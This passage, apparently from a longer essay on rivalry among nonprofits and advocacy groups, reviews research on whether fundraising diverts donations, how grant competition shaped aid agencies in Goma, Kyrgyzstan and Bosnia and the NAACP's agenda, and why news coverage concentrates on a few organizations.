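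Over 20 weeks, the other charities received about as much as they would have without the appeal, and total giving was almost 7 percent higher. If all the disaster money had come at the expense of other charities, they would have lost 4.5 percent of their gifts, which is inconsistent with the data. The appeals therefore produced new giving for the aid agencies and brought other charities' income forward by a few weeks. A study that ended after five weeks would have wrongly found that disaster appeals increase all charities' income. The version that Scharf and colleagues published in 2022 shows the same main pattern.

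Health charities, however, lost about 5 percent over the 20 weeks, but two annual telethons, which raise money for continuing needs, increased gifts to other charities without a later fall. These donors are also unusual, because just over half are among the most generous tenth of British donors and none of them can withdraw money once it is in the account. A gift from an existing balance therefore uses money that would have gone to some charity anyway. Unless the donor then pays in more than planned, another charity eventually receives less, perhaps long after the appeal.

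American tax returns cover a much larger share of donations. Only about 30 percent of households itemize their deductions and so appear in the data, but they make about 84 percent of individual donations. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) used these returns to study the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. Each death increased donations by about $2 million among people who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, and so had probably not suffered losses themselves. Charities in the donors' own areas did not lose income as a result, though the study could not check for losses at charities in other states.

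The tornado study is good evidence that people don't divide a fixed annual sum among charities, but weaker evidence about solicitation, because a tornado creates a new need as well as new appeals. Most organizations send appeals in ordinary weeks, when nothing has happened to make donors more generous.

Routine mailings provide a better comparison. *Dynamic and Competitive Effects of Direct Mailings* (Donkers, van Diepen and Franses, 2009) found that an extra letter from a charity reduced the income from its own later letters. Letters from rival charities increased total giving in the short run, and all these effects disappeared in the long run. But an earlier version of the paper (van Diepen, Donkers and Franses, 2006), which combined the records of three large Dutch charities, concluded that the letters competed for a household's charity budget in the long run. Because the result changed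 between versions, neither long-run conclusion is very secure.

A later study by the same researchers, *Do Charities Get More when They Ask More Often?* (2010), confirmed that a charity's extra mailings mainly reduce its own income. They concluded that charities would gain little from coordinating with one another. If that is right, much excessive mail comes from charities that misjudge their own donors, and it would continue even if they had no rivals.

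### Evidence of diversion

Diversion should be easiest to find among organizations that do similar work. Meer (2017), in *Does fundraising create new giving?*, looked for it on DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public for donations. Some requests qualified for matching grants, which added to donors' gifts. Requests qualified based on their observable features, so Meer could study how matches for some requests affected gifts to others without worrying that sponsors had picked popular ones. Other researchers cite the results as a sign that donors' charity budgets are flexible. However, data from a single website can't show whether its users gave less elsewhere.

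A randomized experiment in Germany points the other way. In *Does online fundraising increase charitable giving?* (2020, revised 2024), Adena and Hager tested Save the Children's fundraising videos across 7,686 postal codes. In November 2017, Facebook users in two thirds of these areas could receive the videos for two weeks, and the other areas got none. By the end of the year, the campaign had increased donations to Save the Children by about €18 per million inhabitants per day, compared with a baseline of €129 in the areas without videos. Each euro of advertising brought in €1.45.

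Adena and Hager also had data on an alliance of 23 similar charities. Donations to these charities fell by an estimated €25 to €59 per million inhabitants per day, depending on the method. On a large donation website, donations to children's projects fell relative to donations to other projects during the campaign. The estimated losses are larger than Save the Children's gain, but they are very imprecise, and only the €59 estimate for the alliance is even weakly significant. Donations to the alliance had already differed between the two groups of areas before the campaign. If the losses were that large, one explanation is that Save the Children's videos took advertising space on Facebook that other charities would have used.

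The campaign raised €1.45 per euro spent, so charities as a whole lost money if more than 45 cents of that €1.45, or just under a third, was diverted from other charities. Because they expect new donors to give again, Adena and Hager put the long-term return at €2.53, which raises the threshold to about 60 percent. The experiment can't establish whether diversion exceeded either threshold, but the campaign was profitable for Save the Children either way.

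Using a model of local donor markets, Gayle estimates that 27 to 31 percent of solicitation spending in the United States was excessive each year from 2008 to 2018, meaning above the level that would be best for charities and donors together. If fundraising takes 15 to 18 percent of donations, the excess is about 4 or 5 cents of each donated dollar. That is a substantial sum nationally, but far below the 80 or 90 percent in the simple contest.

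However, Gayle's estimate assumes that each donor picks one charity or none, so anything that makes one charity more attractive necessarily takes donors from the rest. The model cannot reproduce what happened after the British telethons, when gifts to other charities also rose, so it may overstate the waste. Together, the studies contradict the assumption that total giving is fixed, but they do not establish how much similar organizations take from one another in an ordinary month.

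### Joint appeals and the charities that stay out

Charities can avoid the contest by raising money together. If the five charities in the earlier example appealed jointly and divided the proceeds equally, they would hardly need to solicit, and each would keep 20 instead of 4. But a charity may do better by staying out while the others join. The table shows what happens if some of the five form a joint fund that competes with the remaining charities as a single organization.

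| Members of the joint fund | Total solicitation | Each member keeps | Each outsider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 75 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 67 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 5 | Almost 0 | 20 | – |

A fund of two or three charities leaves its members worse off than before, because outsiders take advantage of the members' restraint. In a fund of four, the members gain a little, but the charity that stayed out gains far more. When all five belong, any one could leave and keep 25 instead of 20 if the other four stayed together. If its departure broke up the fund, it would go back to 4. The fund therefore lasts only if each member believes that the others would not carry on without it.

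Gayle reaches a similar conclusion with the more realistic model. Charities would eliminate the excess if they set their solicitation spending jointly, but each has an incentive to break the agreement, so an independent institution may have to enforce it. In a 2014 paper that Gayle cites, Aldashev, Marini and Verdier examine which kinds of donor markets allow charities to sustain such agreements.

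The joint funds that survive tend to offer members something they could not easily get alone. The United Way, a federation of American community fund drives, has privileged access to many workplaces, where employees can give through payroll deductions. Its member charities usually agree not to solicit during its campaign. When the Disasters Emergency Committee launches an appeal, broadcasters put it on national television and radio, and banks and the Post Office help collect the money. According to CAF's *Wealth advice and philanthropy*, the committee now has 15 members. An aid agency that left would lose its share of the appeal and the free help with broadcasting and collection.

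Joint funds can be cheap to run. Rose-Ackerman reports that the United Way in New Haven spent 5.3 percent of its campaign receipts on fundraising in the late 1970s, plus 5.2 percent on management. But a donor who admires one member charity and dislikes another must either support both or bypass the fund and give directly. Rose-Ackerman therefore expects funds to consist of charities with similar ideologies, and warns that their admission rules can harm charities outside the fund and donors with minority tastes. She accepts funds that donors can bypass as a reasonable compromise, but opposes giving them a monopoly.

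### Fundraising by advocacy groups

Advocacy groups should have the same incentive to ask too often, because they too gain from a gift whether it is new or diverted from another organization. What counts as waste is less clear for them. A letter about hunger feeds people only if the recipient sends money, whereas a letter about a bill in Congress may persuade the recipient or prompt a call to a legislator even if no gift follows. Part of an advocacy group's fundraising budget therefore pays for its advocacy, so the share of income it spends on appeals overstates the waste.

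Donors to advocacy groups may have stronger views than other donors about which organizations deserve money. In one version of Rose-Ackerman's model, donors approve of fundraising that takes money from charities they dislike. A supporter of a radical group may be glad when it takes donations from a moderate rival. An economist who treats the two groups as working for the same cause would count such fundraising as a loss, but the donor would not.

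Charity studies can also miss competition between charity and politics. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues compared gifts to the American Red Cross with federal political donations. In the six weeks after foreign natural disasters, gifts to the Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Six weeks is too short to tell whether donors cancelled their political gifts or postponed them, given the reversals Scharf and colleagues found after week five. Still, an advocacy group may lose as much in donations to an earthquake appeal as to a rival in its own movement. Groups funded mainly by foundation grants would be less affected.

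The case for joint appeals is weaker in advocacy than in disaster relief. Two aid agencies can share the proceeds of an earthquake appeal because donors hardly care which of them delivers the tents. A litigation group and a protest group attract donors partly through their differences, and each could lose supporters who object to paying for the other. The major civil rights organizations did run a joint fund for a time in the 1960s. But members of such a fund would have to trust that they would save more on fundraising than they lost in gifts, and a group with a distinctive program and loyal donors would have the least reason to take that risk.

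## Competition for grants

Many organizations depend more on a few foundations, churches and government agencies for money than on the public. A decision by one of these funders can pay a small group's staff for a year or close its office. Zald and McCarthy note that raising money from individuals takes skill in public relations, while institutions want well-designed programs. Institutional money also comes with conditions. Government agencies audit their grants, foundations are cautious because Congress watches them, and church departments probably impose the fewest restrictions.

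Zald and McCarthy expect institutional funding to increase conflict between inclusive organizations when other groups know about it, because those that can't get the money attack the legitimacy of those that can. They are unsure about exclusive organizations. They also expect more conflict when a funder picks one proposal among many, and more cooperation when it makes grants to coalitions.

According to a 1978 study by Lawson, more institutional money for the tenants' rights movement in New York City produced a wider variety of tenant organizations and also more competition for the funds. This complicates the prediction that conflict grows when resources shrink. New funds can attract new groups, and when there are only a few funders, each applicant can see who received the grant it wanted.

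The simple fundraising contest, in which groups compete for a fixed total, describes grants better than it describes public appeals. A foundation with a set annual budget gives close to a fixed total, while research on individual donors contradicts the idea that they do. If ten equally good groups apply for a single grant of $100,000, each can justify spending up to $10,000 of staff time on its proposal. Some of that work may be useful planning, but nine of the ten groups will not get the grant to carry out their plans.

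### Relief contracts in Goma

An organization that wins a grant is still insecure if the grant soon expires. In *The NGO Scramble*, Cooley and Ron (2002) studied aid organizations that depended on short contracts, which in war relief usually lasted three to six months. An agency had to hire staff, rent offices and lease equipment for each contract, and could recover these costs only by winning more contracts. It also received a percentage of each contract's value for overhead, which helped pay for its headquarters.

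In 1994, Hutu extremists carried out a genocide against Rwanda's Tutsis and then lost the war. Afterward, about 1.5 million Hutus fled to Tanzania and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). Some 800,000 lived in camps around the Zairean town of Goma, where about 200 organizations competed for more than $1 billion in relief contracts. Hutu fighters, some of them suspected war criminals, regrouped nearby. They recruited among the refugees, sold some of the relief supplies and used the camps as bases for attacks on Rwanda.

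Cooley and Ron drew on 35 conversations with staff of a respected nonprofit agency they call Refugee Help. At the peak of the crisis, its Goma contracts paid for 13 percent of its headquarters costs. Managers recalled that visitors from headquarters mostly asked how many contracts they had, when the contracts expired and who else wanted them. Many staff members saw that the aid was helping the militants, but the agency never held an internal conference or wrote a position paper about it. One former manager said that nobody had forbidden or requested such work.

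The agencies could have jointly threatened to stop distributing food unless someone drove out the militias. But Refugee Help could not rely on the others. During a security crisis in one camp, another agency signaled that it would immediately take over Refugee Help's contract if Refugee Help suspended distribution even briefly. The large number of agencies also made a joint protest harder. Suppose a stoppage works only if every agency joins, and each rival is 90 percent likely to join, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them join is 73 percent. With nine it is 39 percent, and with twenty it is 12 percent.

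Competition was only one reason for the silence. Staff also mentioned the frantic pace of work and fear of violence from the militants. Even a full debate might have ended in a decision to stay, because the agency was helping thousands of people. But the Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières refused to bid for new contracts and campaigned for limits on the militants' presence. Cooley and Ron see this as support for their argument, since the group could protest only by leaving the contract system. Its decision also shows that an organization could resist the pressure to compete.

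### Kyrgyzstan and Bosnia

In Kyrgyzstan, the contractors were mostly for-profit companies that advised the government on economic reform under one-year renewable contracts. Donors often asked Kyrgyz officials whether to renew a contractor's project, so contractors had good reason not to complain about them. One firm, Barents Group, helped draft a tax code with two rates of personal tax. The version adopted in 1996 had six rates, along with exemptions for regional administrators and other interests, and tax revenue fell. The United States Agency for International Development still renewed the firm's fiscal reform project in 2001, for the eighth consecutive year. Cooley and Ron found only one project among dozens that contractors had ended because officials would not cooperate.

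Contractors also paid for foreign trips that could cost more than $100,000 each, and one contractor acknowledged that the trips were in effect bribes. Rivalry among the donors added to the waste. Contractors for three donors each drafted a separate pension reform, and an official on one project said they should have pooled their resources instead of each spending six months on data and plans.

In Bosnia, organizations competed more for prestige and a useful role than for contracts. When war began in the former Yugoslavia, the International Committee of the Red Cross was the only organization that inspected prisoner-of-war camps. Its delegates insisted on seeing every part of a prison and interviewing prisoners alone. They also registered each prisoner so that they would notice if one disappeared. United Nations troops and European Community monitors later began their own inspections. Both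 wanted to protect prisoners, but they also needed to show skeptical governments that they were achieving something.

Having two other organizations inspect the camps alongside the Red Cross weakened oversight. Their inspectors had little training, usually did not insist on private interviews and kept no register of prisoners, so camp commanders preferred them. When the Red Cross asked for access, commanders often replied that one of the other two had already visited, sometimes when neither had.

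Cooley and Ron do not attribute this to bad character. A relief manager who reported a failing project put colleagues' jobs at risk, and the contract might go to a rival that kept quiet. Current contracts also paid for the trained staff, trucks and radios that an agency would need in the next emergency. A manager could therefore sincerely believe that protecting the contract would help protect future refugees. The same reasoning could tempt an advocacy group whose grant is up for renewal, although it has no food deliveries to protect.

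The three cases illustrate this mechanism but are a weak test of it, because Cooley and Ron do not compare them with similar projects under longer contracts. Kyrgyz officials might have weakened the reforms under any contract. The strongest evidence comes from Goma, where staff of a nonprofit with a stated commitment to ethics described how the contracts affected them.

### Changing the cause to suit the patron

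Funders can influence what organizations work on as well as what they report. After the Bosnian war, local groups that had helped people recover from psychological trauma moved into reconstruction when donors' priorities changed, although many had no expertise in it.

The political scientist Clifford Bob describes a similar process among protest movements in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005). Local movements that want foreign support far outnumber the international organizations able to provide it. Those organizations prefer causes that fit their own goals, methods and need for support at home, so the movements emphasize whatever grievances fit best. One of Bob's main cases is the Ogoni, a minority in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta. Their leaders, including the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, at first won little support abroad when they demanded political autonomy and a share of oil revenue.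 They gained much more after they stressed the environmental damage done by oil companies, especially Shell.

The pollution was real, and the Ogoni had complained of it before. But a grievance that foreigners understand can displace one that matters more to a movement's members. Neighboring groups with comparable grievances attracted less help, so Bob also concludes that international attention is a poor guide to which groups need help most.

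### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a foundation redirected the NAACP from fighting racial violence to fighting school segregation. She calls this *movement capture*, in which funders use their money to influence the decisions of an organization that needs it. In the early 1920s the NAACP was best known for its campaign against lynching. It had helped get an anti-lynching bill through the House of Representatives, although the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a fair trial must be free from mob domination.

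The American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund, was the NAACP's first large donor. Charles Garland had created it with a $1 million inheritance that he did not want, and most of its directors were white radicals. The fund received 320 applications in its first round of grants and approved 49, including one for $2,500 toward the NAACP's anti-lynching campaign. Garland had asked the directors not to use the money to control the groups they supported.

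In May 1929, as the money ran down, the directors stopped accepting applications and decided to fund only projects that they or their committees sponsored. A committee then proposed a campaign for Black Americans' legal rights that would cost about $300,000, with only $10,000 for work on lynching. The final version, in 1930, cost $100,000 and left out lynching. It called for lawsuits over schools, segregated railroad cars, jury discrimination and residential segregation. The committee recommended the NAACP over the ACLU partly because the NAACP had achieved more per dollar, and cited *Moore*, a case about mob violence, as proof. The directors approved the plan by six votes to five.

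Walter White of the NAACP had delayed sending cost estimates to Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer. When White finally sent a draft along the lines Ernst wanted, he added that he had "no pride of authorship." The Great Depression then reduced the Fund's assets, and in 1933 the directors approved only $10,000, with the possibility of more later. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's lawyer, decided this was too little for national campaigns on both education and transportation, so he concentrated on education. Francis also examined the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply.

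Other scholars think the NAACP was short of money and made a strategic choice. Francis accepts that it needed money but replies that this explanation ignores the unequal power of white funders and Black leaders, and the resistance White expressed in his letters. The letters suggest that White disliked the Fund's growing influence. They are weaker evidence that the Fund alone chose education, since its plan covered four subjects and Houston himself made the final selection. James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP, also sat on the committee that wrote the plan. The failure of the anti-lynching bill may have given the NAACP its own reasons to try something else, though it continued to lobby Congress about lynching.

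### Whether grants favor moderates

The Garland Fund's directors were hardly moderates, and some objected to the plan because they doubted that lawsuits were the right method. A funder can therefore change what a movement works on without making its demands milder. Tim Bartley's 2007 study of forest certification, a system of labels for wood from well-managed forests, describes how a group of American foundations coordinated their grants to build certification as a new field. They supported both groups that developed the standards and protest groups whose campaigns pushed retailers to buy certified wood. The foundations could use disruptive protest as long as it created demand for the solution they favored.

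The *channeling thesis* holds that elite money favors moderate and professional groups and so steers a movement away from disruption. Pamela Oliver's University of Wisconsin course notes list two works that support at least part of it. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (Jenkins and Eckert, 1986) extended an earlier data series on the Black movement and found that elite money went mostly to moderates. A 2016 review by Corrigall-Brown reports that funders can steer movements toward less contentious tactics and more bureaucratic organization. According to Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement*, the Ford Foundation supported dozens of civil rights groups between 1965 and 1970, but two organizations received by far the largest grants.

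Grants can make a movement more moderate even if no organization changes its views. If a movement has five moderate and five radical groups with budgets of $100,000 each, and a foundation gives each moderate group another $100,000, the moderates' share of the movement's spending rises from half to two thirds. To show that grants also make radical groups more moderate, a researcher would have to find groups that changed their demands or tactics after receiving money or in the hope of receiving it.

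Critics of the thesis reply that foundations follow protest instead of directing it. Jenkins and Halcli studied foundation grants to social movements between 1953 and 1990 and concluded that this funding was "overwhelmingly reactive" to the movements' own protests. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes this conclusion but also gives examples that fit it less well. In 1953, before the mass protests in the South, one foundation began to support the NAACP and two others began to fund voter education at the Highlander center in Tennessee.

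The two positions are compatible, because protest may determine when foundations give while the foundations' preferences determine who receives the money. It is harder to know what would have happened without the grants. Professional groups can continue their work after protest subsides, provided someone pays their staff. The NAACP's school litigation lasted for two decades before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Even Francis, who argues that the Garland Fund's grant displaced another campaign, believes that *Brown* would not have happened without the money.

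### Grants that reduce rivalry

Cooley and Ron recommend longer grants that reputable organizations can spend as they see fit. They do not test this, but they cite Catholic Relief Services, which has turned down government and United Nations contracts it considered misguided. It could usually do so because Catholic dioceses offered other funding. This suggests that secure income makes an organization more independent, though not necessarily more cooperative.

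Longer grant terms also reduce the number of contests. A foundation that supports 30 groups with one-year grants has 30 places to fill every year. With staggered three-year grants, it has only ten. Groups then spend less time on applications, but newcomers find it harder to get in and weak organizations keep their places longer.

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and make decisions together. This could have prevented the three competing pension plans in Kyrgyzstan. But a group that one foundation rejects can normally try another, and a pool removes that option. Pooling may reduce duplication while making each decision matter more to applicants. The case for pooled funds rests mainly on the harm that uncoordinated donors have done, and this doesn't directly show that pooling reduces conflict.

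Coalition grants follow most directly from Zald and McCarthy's second prediction, though they illustrate it rather than test it. The Ford Foundation funded the Southwest Council of La Raza to get existing Mexican American organizations in several states to act together. New York's tenant groups formed federations partly for their own reasons, since the state legislature could give them both favorable laws and money. An alliance that groups form partly for their own reasons has a better chance of outlasting any one grant. When a funder brings groups together, they may cooperate only while it pays, and they still have to agree on how to divide the money.

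Zald and McCarthy warn that funders tend to see having many small organizations as inefficient, and they cite James Q. Wilson's view that a movement with several organizations may win more support and achieve more change. Other researchers they cite found that variety encourages new tactics and makes a movement harder for the authorities to suppress. A dominant funder can remove this variety without settling the disagreements behind it. If it funds only a coalition, a group that objects to the coalition's position must either keep quiet or give up its share of the money. The funder may then mistake the group's silence for agreement.

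## Which organizations win news coverage

A group that funders pass over can still reach the public if reporters cover it. Coverage brings in members and donors, suggests to officials that the group represents a constituency, and helps it claim credit for victories later. But newspapers have limited space and few reporters, who prefer official sources to activists, so the organizations in a movement compete for the remaining coverage.

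Reporters on deadline call familiar sources who answer quickly and have been reliable. A story rarely needs more than one or two groups to represent a movement, so the same groups tend to appear repeatedly. The political scientist Grossmann, who measured the prominence of 1,710 organizations in Washington media reports, argues that groups become prominent when others take them for granted as spokespersons for some part of the public. This is a form of the symbolic dominance that Zald and McCarthy describe.

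### How concentrated coverage is

*All the Movements Fit to Print* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2009) identified 1,247 national American movement organizations and counted their mentions in the *New York Times* across the whole twentieth century, 298,359 in all. The AFL-CIO, together with the two labor federations that merged to form it, had 41,718 mentions, or 14 percent, more than three times as many as either the American Legion, a veterans' group, or the NAACP, which came next. The top 30 organizations, 2.4 percent of the list, had nearly three fifths of all mentions, and 300 had none.

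Coverage is also lopsided within movements. The table shows the share of each movement's coverage that went to its leading organization, calculated from Amenta and colleagues' counts.

| Movement | Organizations | Most covered | Its share of the movement's mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties | 6 | ACLU | 96% |
| Nativist and supremacist | 63 | Ku Klux Klan | 64% |
| Veterans | 17 | American Legion | 56% |
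| African American civil rights | 62 | NAACP | 43% |
| Women's rights | 124 | League of Women Voters | 42% |
| Labor | 141 | AFL-CIO | 39% |
| Environment | 132 | Sierra Club | 21% |

Thrall's *The Myth of the Outside Strategy* (2006) examined coverage of 244 interest groups in 14 major newspapers, two news magazines and the three largest television networks. According to the summary in Lumen Learning's open textbook on American government, the most covered group in each of four policy areas received around 40 percent of that area's coverage. Twelve groups, 5 percent of the sample, received about 68 percent of the coverage, and 34 percent of the groups appeared in no stories. The Sierra Club again led the environmental groups, with a larger share than in the *Times* count. This may be because the *Times* count covers a whole century and so includes many organizations that were prominent only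 before or after the Sierra Club's best years.

The most extreme figures come from human rights. *New media, old problems in human rights* (Stecuła and Thrall, 2014) describes a study of coverage in major world publications from 2010 to 2012 of 257 groups that work across borders. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Oxfam received half of all the coverage, and the top 26 groups received 91 percent. *Diversity in the News* (2016) also found high concentration in Britain, Spain and Denmark, so the pattern is not limited to English-language media.

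A group with hundreds of employees publishes more reports and files more lawsuits than a group with two, so even an unbiased newspaper would cover it more. The concentration of coverage on a few groups therefore does not prove that reporters favor famous ones. To learn what reporters reward, researchers have to compare groups that differ in some ways but are similar in others, such as size.

### Organizational capacity

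Andrews and Caren (2010) made such a comparison in *Making the News* by starting with the organizations instead of the news. They surveyed 187 environmental groups in North Carolina in 2002 and 2003, from volunteer clubs to professional offices, and then collected every relevant article from 2004 and 2005 in 11 daily newspapers. They found 2,095 articles and gave more weight to those that were long, ran on the front page, included a picture or named the group prominently. 41 percent of the groups received no coverage at all. The average group appeared about once in each newspaper over the two years, while one group appeared 69 times in a single paper. Andrews and Caren don't report the top group's share of the coverage.

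Groups with more staff received more coverage. *Making the news*, a Journalist's Resource summary of the study, reports roughly one extra article per newspaper for every two additional employees. Groups with at least 400 members also did well, and groups with fewer than 30 did worst. Organizations with no individual members did better than the smallest membership groups, probably because they could offer professional expertise. Being close to a newspaper's offices helped considerably, but a group's age and its ties to other groups made no clear difference. Groups that focused on preserving wildlife and parks received less coverage than others, perhaps because local papers care more about growth and the local economy.

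Seeking press attention seemed to matter less than having something to offer reporters. Groups that issued press releases and knew reporters received more coverage, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Andrews and Caren controlled for staff, membership and other characteristics. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the most cited groups in the study, often does not have to approach reporters. Its media director in the state told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that reporters called because of the group's expertise in science, economics and law.

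Budgets predict coverage in both of Thrall's studies. Few of the human rights groups with budgets under about $10 million a year received much attention. Money pays for press officers, lawsuits, and events with good pictures. It also pays for research that a newspaper could not afford to do itself. Communication scholars call such help an *information subsidy* because it lowers the cost of producing a story.

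A small group can sometimes provide this help without a large budget. *More Bang for the Buck*, a study of 1,176 domestic election-monitoring organizations in 118 countries, found that the most successful groups were not necessarily the richest. Frequent contact with journalists, a narrow focus and professional staff could partly make up for a lack of money. Election monitors may have an easier time than most groups, since reporters covering a disputed vote badly need their information. Even so, the result suggests that specializing has an advantage that Soule and King's survival figures do not measure. A group that knows one subject thoroughly can become the first one reporters call about it, even if its narrow focus makes it financially fragile.

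Reporters also find it hard to check how much capacity a group has. The Christian Coalition, a religious conservative organization, was the most covered group in one of the four policy areas Thrall studied. According to Lumen Learning's textbook, journalists accepted the Coalition leaders' claims for years, until former leaders told the press that the membership figures were inflated. An organization that exaggerates its size may therefore take coverage from more honest allies.

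### Disruption and extremity

A group with little money can instead try to make news by disrupting something or saying something shocking. Amenta and colleagues tested how far disruption helps whole movements. They examined 31 movements year by year, 2,153 cases in all, and looked for years in which the *Times* mentioned a movement's organizations at least 365 times. They also recorded four conditions: whether any of the movement's organizations had used disruptive tactics such as strikes or occupations, whether at least 30 organizations were active, whether the government was enforcing a major policy that benefited the movement's constituency, and whether a sympathetic party controlled both the presidency and Congress.

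| Conditions present | Cases | Cases with daily coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption, many organizations and an enforced policy | 102 | 89 |
| Disruption only | 118 | 3 |
| Many organizations only | 23 | 0 |
| Enforced policy only | 349 | 4 |
| None of the four | 881 | 9 |

The first row combines years with and without a sympathetic government; having one made little difference at this level of coverage. Disruption almost never brought daily coverage by itself, but it was usually one of the factors present when a movement received daily coverage. Most of the cases in the first row come from the labor movement, so the finding depends heavily on that movement, although Amenta and colleagues report consistent results when they exclude it.

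Disruption seems to matter most for news coverage while a movement is young. Between 1930 and 1947, coverage of labor organizations closely tracked the number of strikes (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). After 1954, coverage followed the unionized share of the workforce almost as closely. A movement may first get into the news through disruption and stay there because its organizations have become large and familiar.

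These results cannot show which organization benefits from the trouble, because a wildcat strike by one union may lead reporters to call the national federation for comment. The totals for individual organizations suggest that militant groups can win a lot of attention themselves. The Black Panther Party, founded in 1966, averaged about 100 mentions a year in the *Times* through 1999, while the National Urban League, founded in 1910, averaged about 28. But a mention may come from coverage of a criminal trial rather than of a group's demands, and the Ku Klux Klan ranked fifth among all organizations. Media researchers therefore distinguish attention from *standing*, which a group has when journalists treat it as a legitimate voice on the issue.

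In North Carolina, groups that took part in demonstrations received about 2.7 times as much weighted coverage as otherwise similar groups that did not. A confrontational strategy was associated with less coverage, about 38 percent less for each additional point on Andrews and Caren's five-point scale, which included lawsuits, boycotts, disruptive action and a lack of interest in appearing moderate. The two findings are compatible because organizers now plan most demonstrations with the authorities, and a peaceful crowd is a sign of public support. However, fewer than 6 percent of the groups had used confrontational protest such as occupying public spaces, so the study is a weak test of serious disruption. It also covers a mature movement in local newspapers, a setting where the labor history suggests capacity would matter more.

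The sociologist Christopher Bail found stronger evidence that extreme organizations win coverage in *The Fringe Effect* (2012). He compared 1,084 press releases about Muslims from 120 American civil society organizations with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008, using plagiarism-detection software to identify the releases whose language reappeared in the news. Most of the organizations presented Muslims favorably after the September 11 attacks, but a few fringe groups with anti-Muslim messages influenced coverage far out of proportion to their number. Bail attributes this to their displays of fear and anger, which the media amplified. The publicity then helped the groups form ties with more established organizations, which moved once-fringe positions toward the mainstream.

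Bail's method is better than counting mentions because it tracks whether a group's own message reaches the news. It also includes the many organizations that failed to get attention, which case studies of famous campaigns leave out. But the attacks had made audiences unusually frightened, and the groups were on opposing sides of the issue. Emotional messages might help a radical group less when it competes with moderate allies on a subject that doesn't frighten people.

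Staging an event for the press is much less reliable than these successes suggest. For *Soundbitten* (2011), the sociologist Sarah Sobieraj studied 50 activist organizations around two presidential campaigns. Many rehearsed short statements for reporters and planned events for the cameras, but these efforts mostly failed to get coverage. Journalists wanted activists to seem authentic and distrusted those who sounded like public relations staff. Politicians who repeat rehearsed lines still get quoted, because their office makes them newsworthy. Activists who concentrated on the media also had less time for other political work and often neglected the passersby they could have talked to.

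Competition for news coverage is especially strong during a presidential campaign, so the same groups might have done better in a quieter month. Still, Sobieraj's findings help explain why small groups may turn to more drastic tactics. A small group whose polite, well-prepared event gets no coverage has little to lose by trying something more extreme, unless its supporters object.

### Attention on social media

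Stecuła and Thrall found little sign that, as of December 2012, social media had weakened the advantage of large organizations, even though it lets a group publish without persuading an editor. The top tenth of the human rights groups they studied had 92 percent of the Twitter followers, 90 percent of the YouTube views and 81 percent of the Facebook likes. On each platform, the less visible half of the groups received about as much attention as an average individual user. Groups that did well in the traditional news generally did well online too.

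The best-known exception is *Kony 2012*, a video about the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony by a small organization called Invisible Children. By 2014 it had almost 100 million views on YouTube. Human Rights Watch, which was far better known, had released its own video about Kony in 2010, and that video had about 60,000 views after four years. Hardly any small groups surpass a famous one by so much, and nobody has found a dependable way to do it again.

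Stecuła and Thrall think news coverage gives groups an advantage online, but their comparison is largely descriptive, and a large budget could produce both news coverage and online attention. Their figures also describe platforms where users mostly saw posts from accounts they followed. On platforms that recommend posts from strangers, follower counts matter less, and a single provocative post may reach more people. The data are from 2012, so they cannot show whether recommending posts this way spreads attention among more organizations or only changes which ones get it.

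### Whether allies gain or lose

When one organization gets more coverage, its allies may get less because reporters have limited space, or more because the first group's news makes editors interested in the issue. Shares of coverage don't show which happened, because a group's share can grow even when its allies also get more coverage. Fundraising appeals could likewise hurt or help allies.

Suppose newspapers mention one group in a movement 40 times a year and its allies a total of 60 times. The group then starts a protest campaign that raises its share of the mentions from 40 to 60 percent. If total mentions rise from 100 to 120, the allies' mentions fall to 48. If the total rises to 150, they still have 60, and if it doubles, they have 80. In this example, the allies lose coverage unless the campaign increases the total by at least half.

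There are only mixed hints about whether organizations crowd each other out of the news. From 1955 to 1986, mentions of women's and abortion rights organizations in the *Times* rose almost exactly in step with the number of such organizations, so they were evidently not dividing a fixed amount of coverage. But a few organizations received most of the coverage, and growing public interest in women's rights could have increased both the number of groups and the number of articles. Andrews and Caren found that an environmental group's coverage in North Carolina did not depend on how many other environmental groups were in its county. This is evidence against strong crowding, but the number of nearby groups is a poor measure of how much news they make.

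A better test would start with an event that suddenly put one organization in the news for reasons unrelated to its allies, such as a court ruling in a case it had filed years earlier. Researchers could then follow the allies' coverage for several months, since an early gain might disappear later, as it did for British charities after disaster appeals. They would also need a record of what the allies were doing. For protests, they can use police permits, which earlier researchers have compared with news reports to see which protests newspapers ignored. The content of the articles would matter too, because an ally mentioned only as a contrast to the protesters has gained less than one whose proposal is discussed.

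Even with this test, researchers could mistake an organization's choice to avoid coverage for a failure to win it. An established organization may decline to comment when an extremist on its own side is in the news, because a quotation would remind readers that the two belong to the same movement. Its coverage would then fall even though reporters had asked for comment.

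## Claiming credit for shared victories

Several organizations have usually worked for a new law, and news stories about the victory help an organization most when they name it as the cause. Each organization soon has to raise money again, and members renew if they believe their dues achieved something. Foundations judge a new proposal partly by the results of the last grant, and officials call the groups that seem able to deliver votes or expertise. Each organization therefore has a reason to engage in *credit-claiming*, which means persuading an audience that it caused a welcome result, and its rivals want credit for the same result.

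The idea of credit-claiming comes from research on legislators. In *Congress* (1974), Mayhew describes how members of Congress try to convince people that they personally caused the government to do something those people wanted. A voter who believes this has a reason to reelect the member, who may do it again. A donor can reason the same way about an advocacy group.

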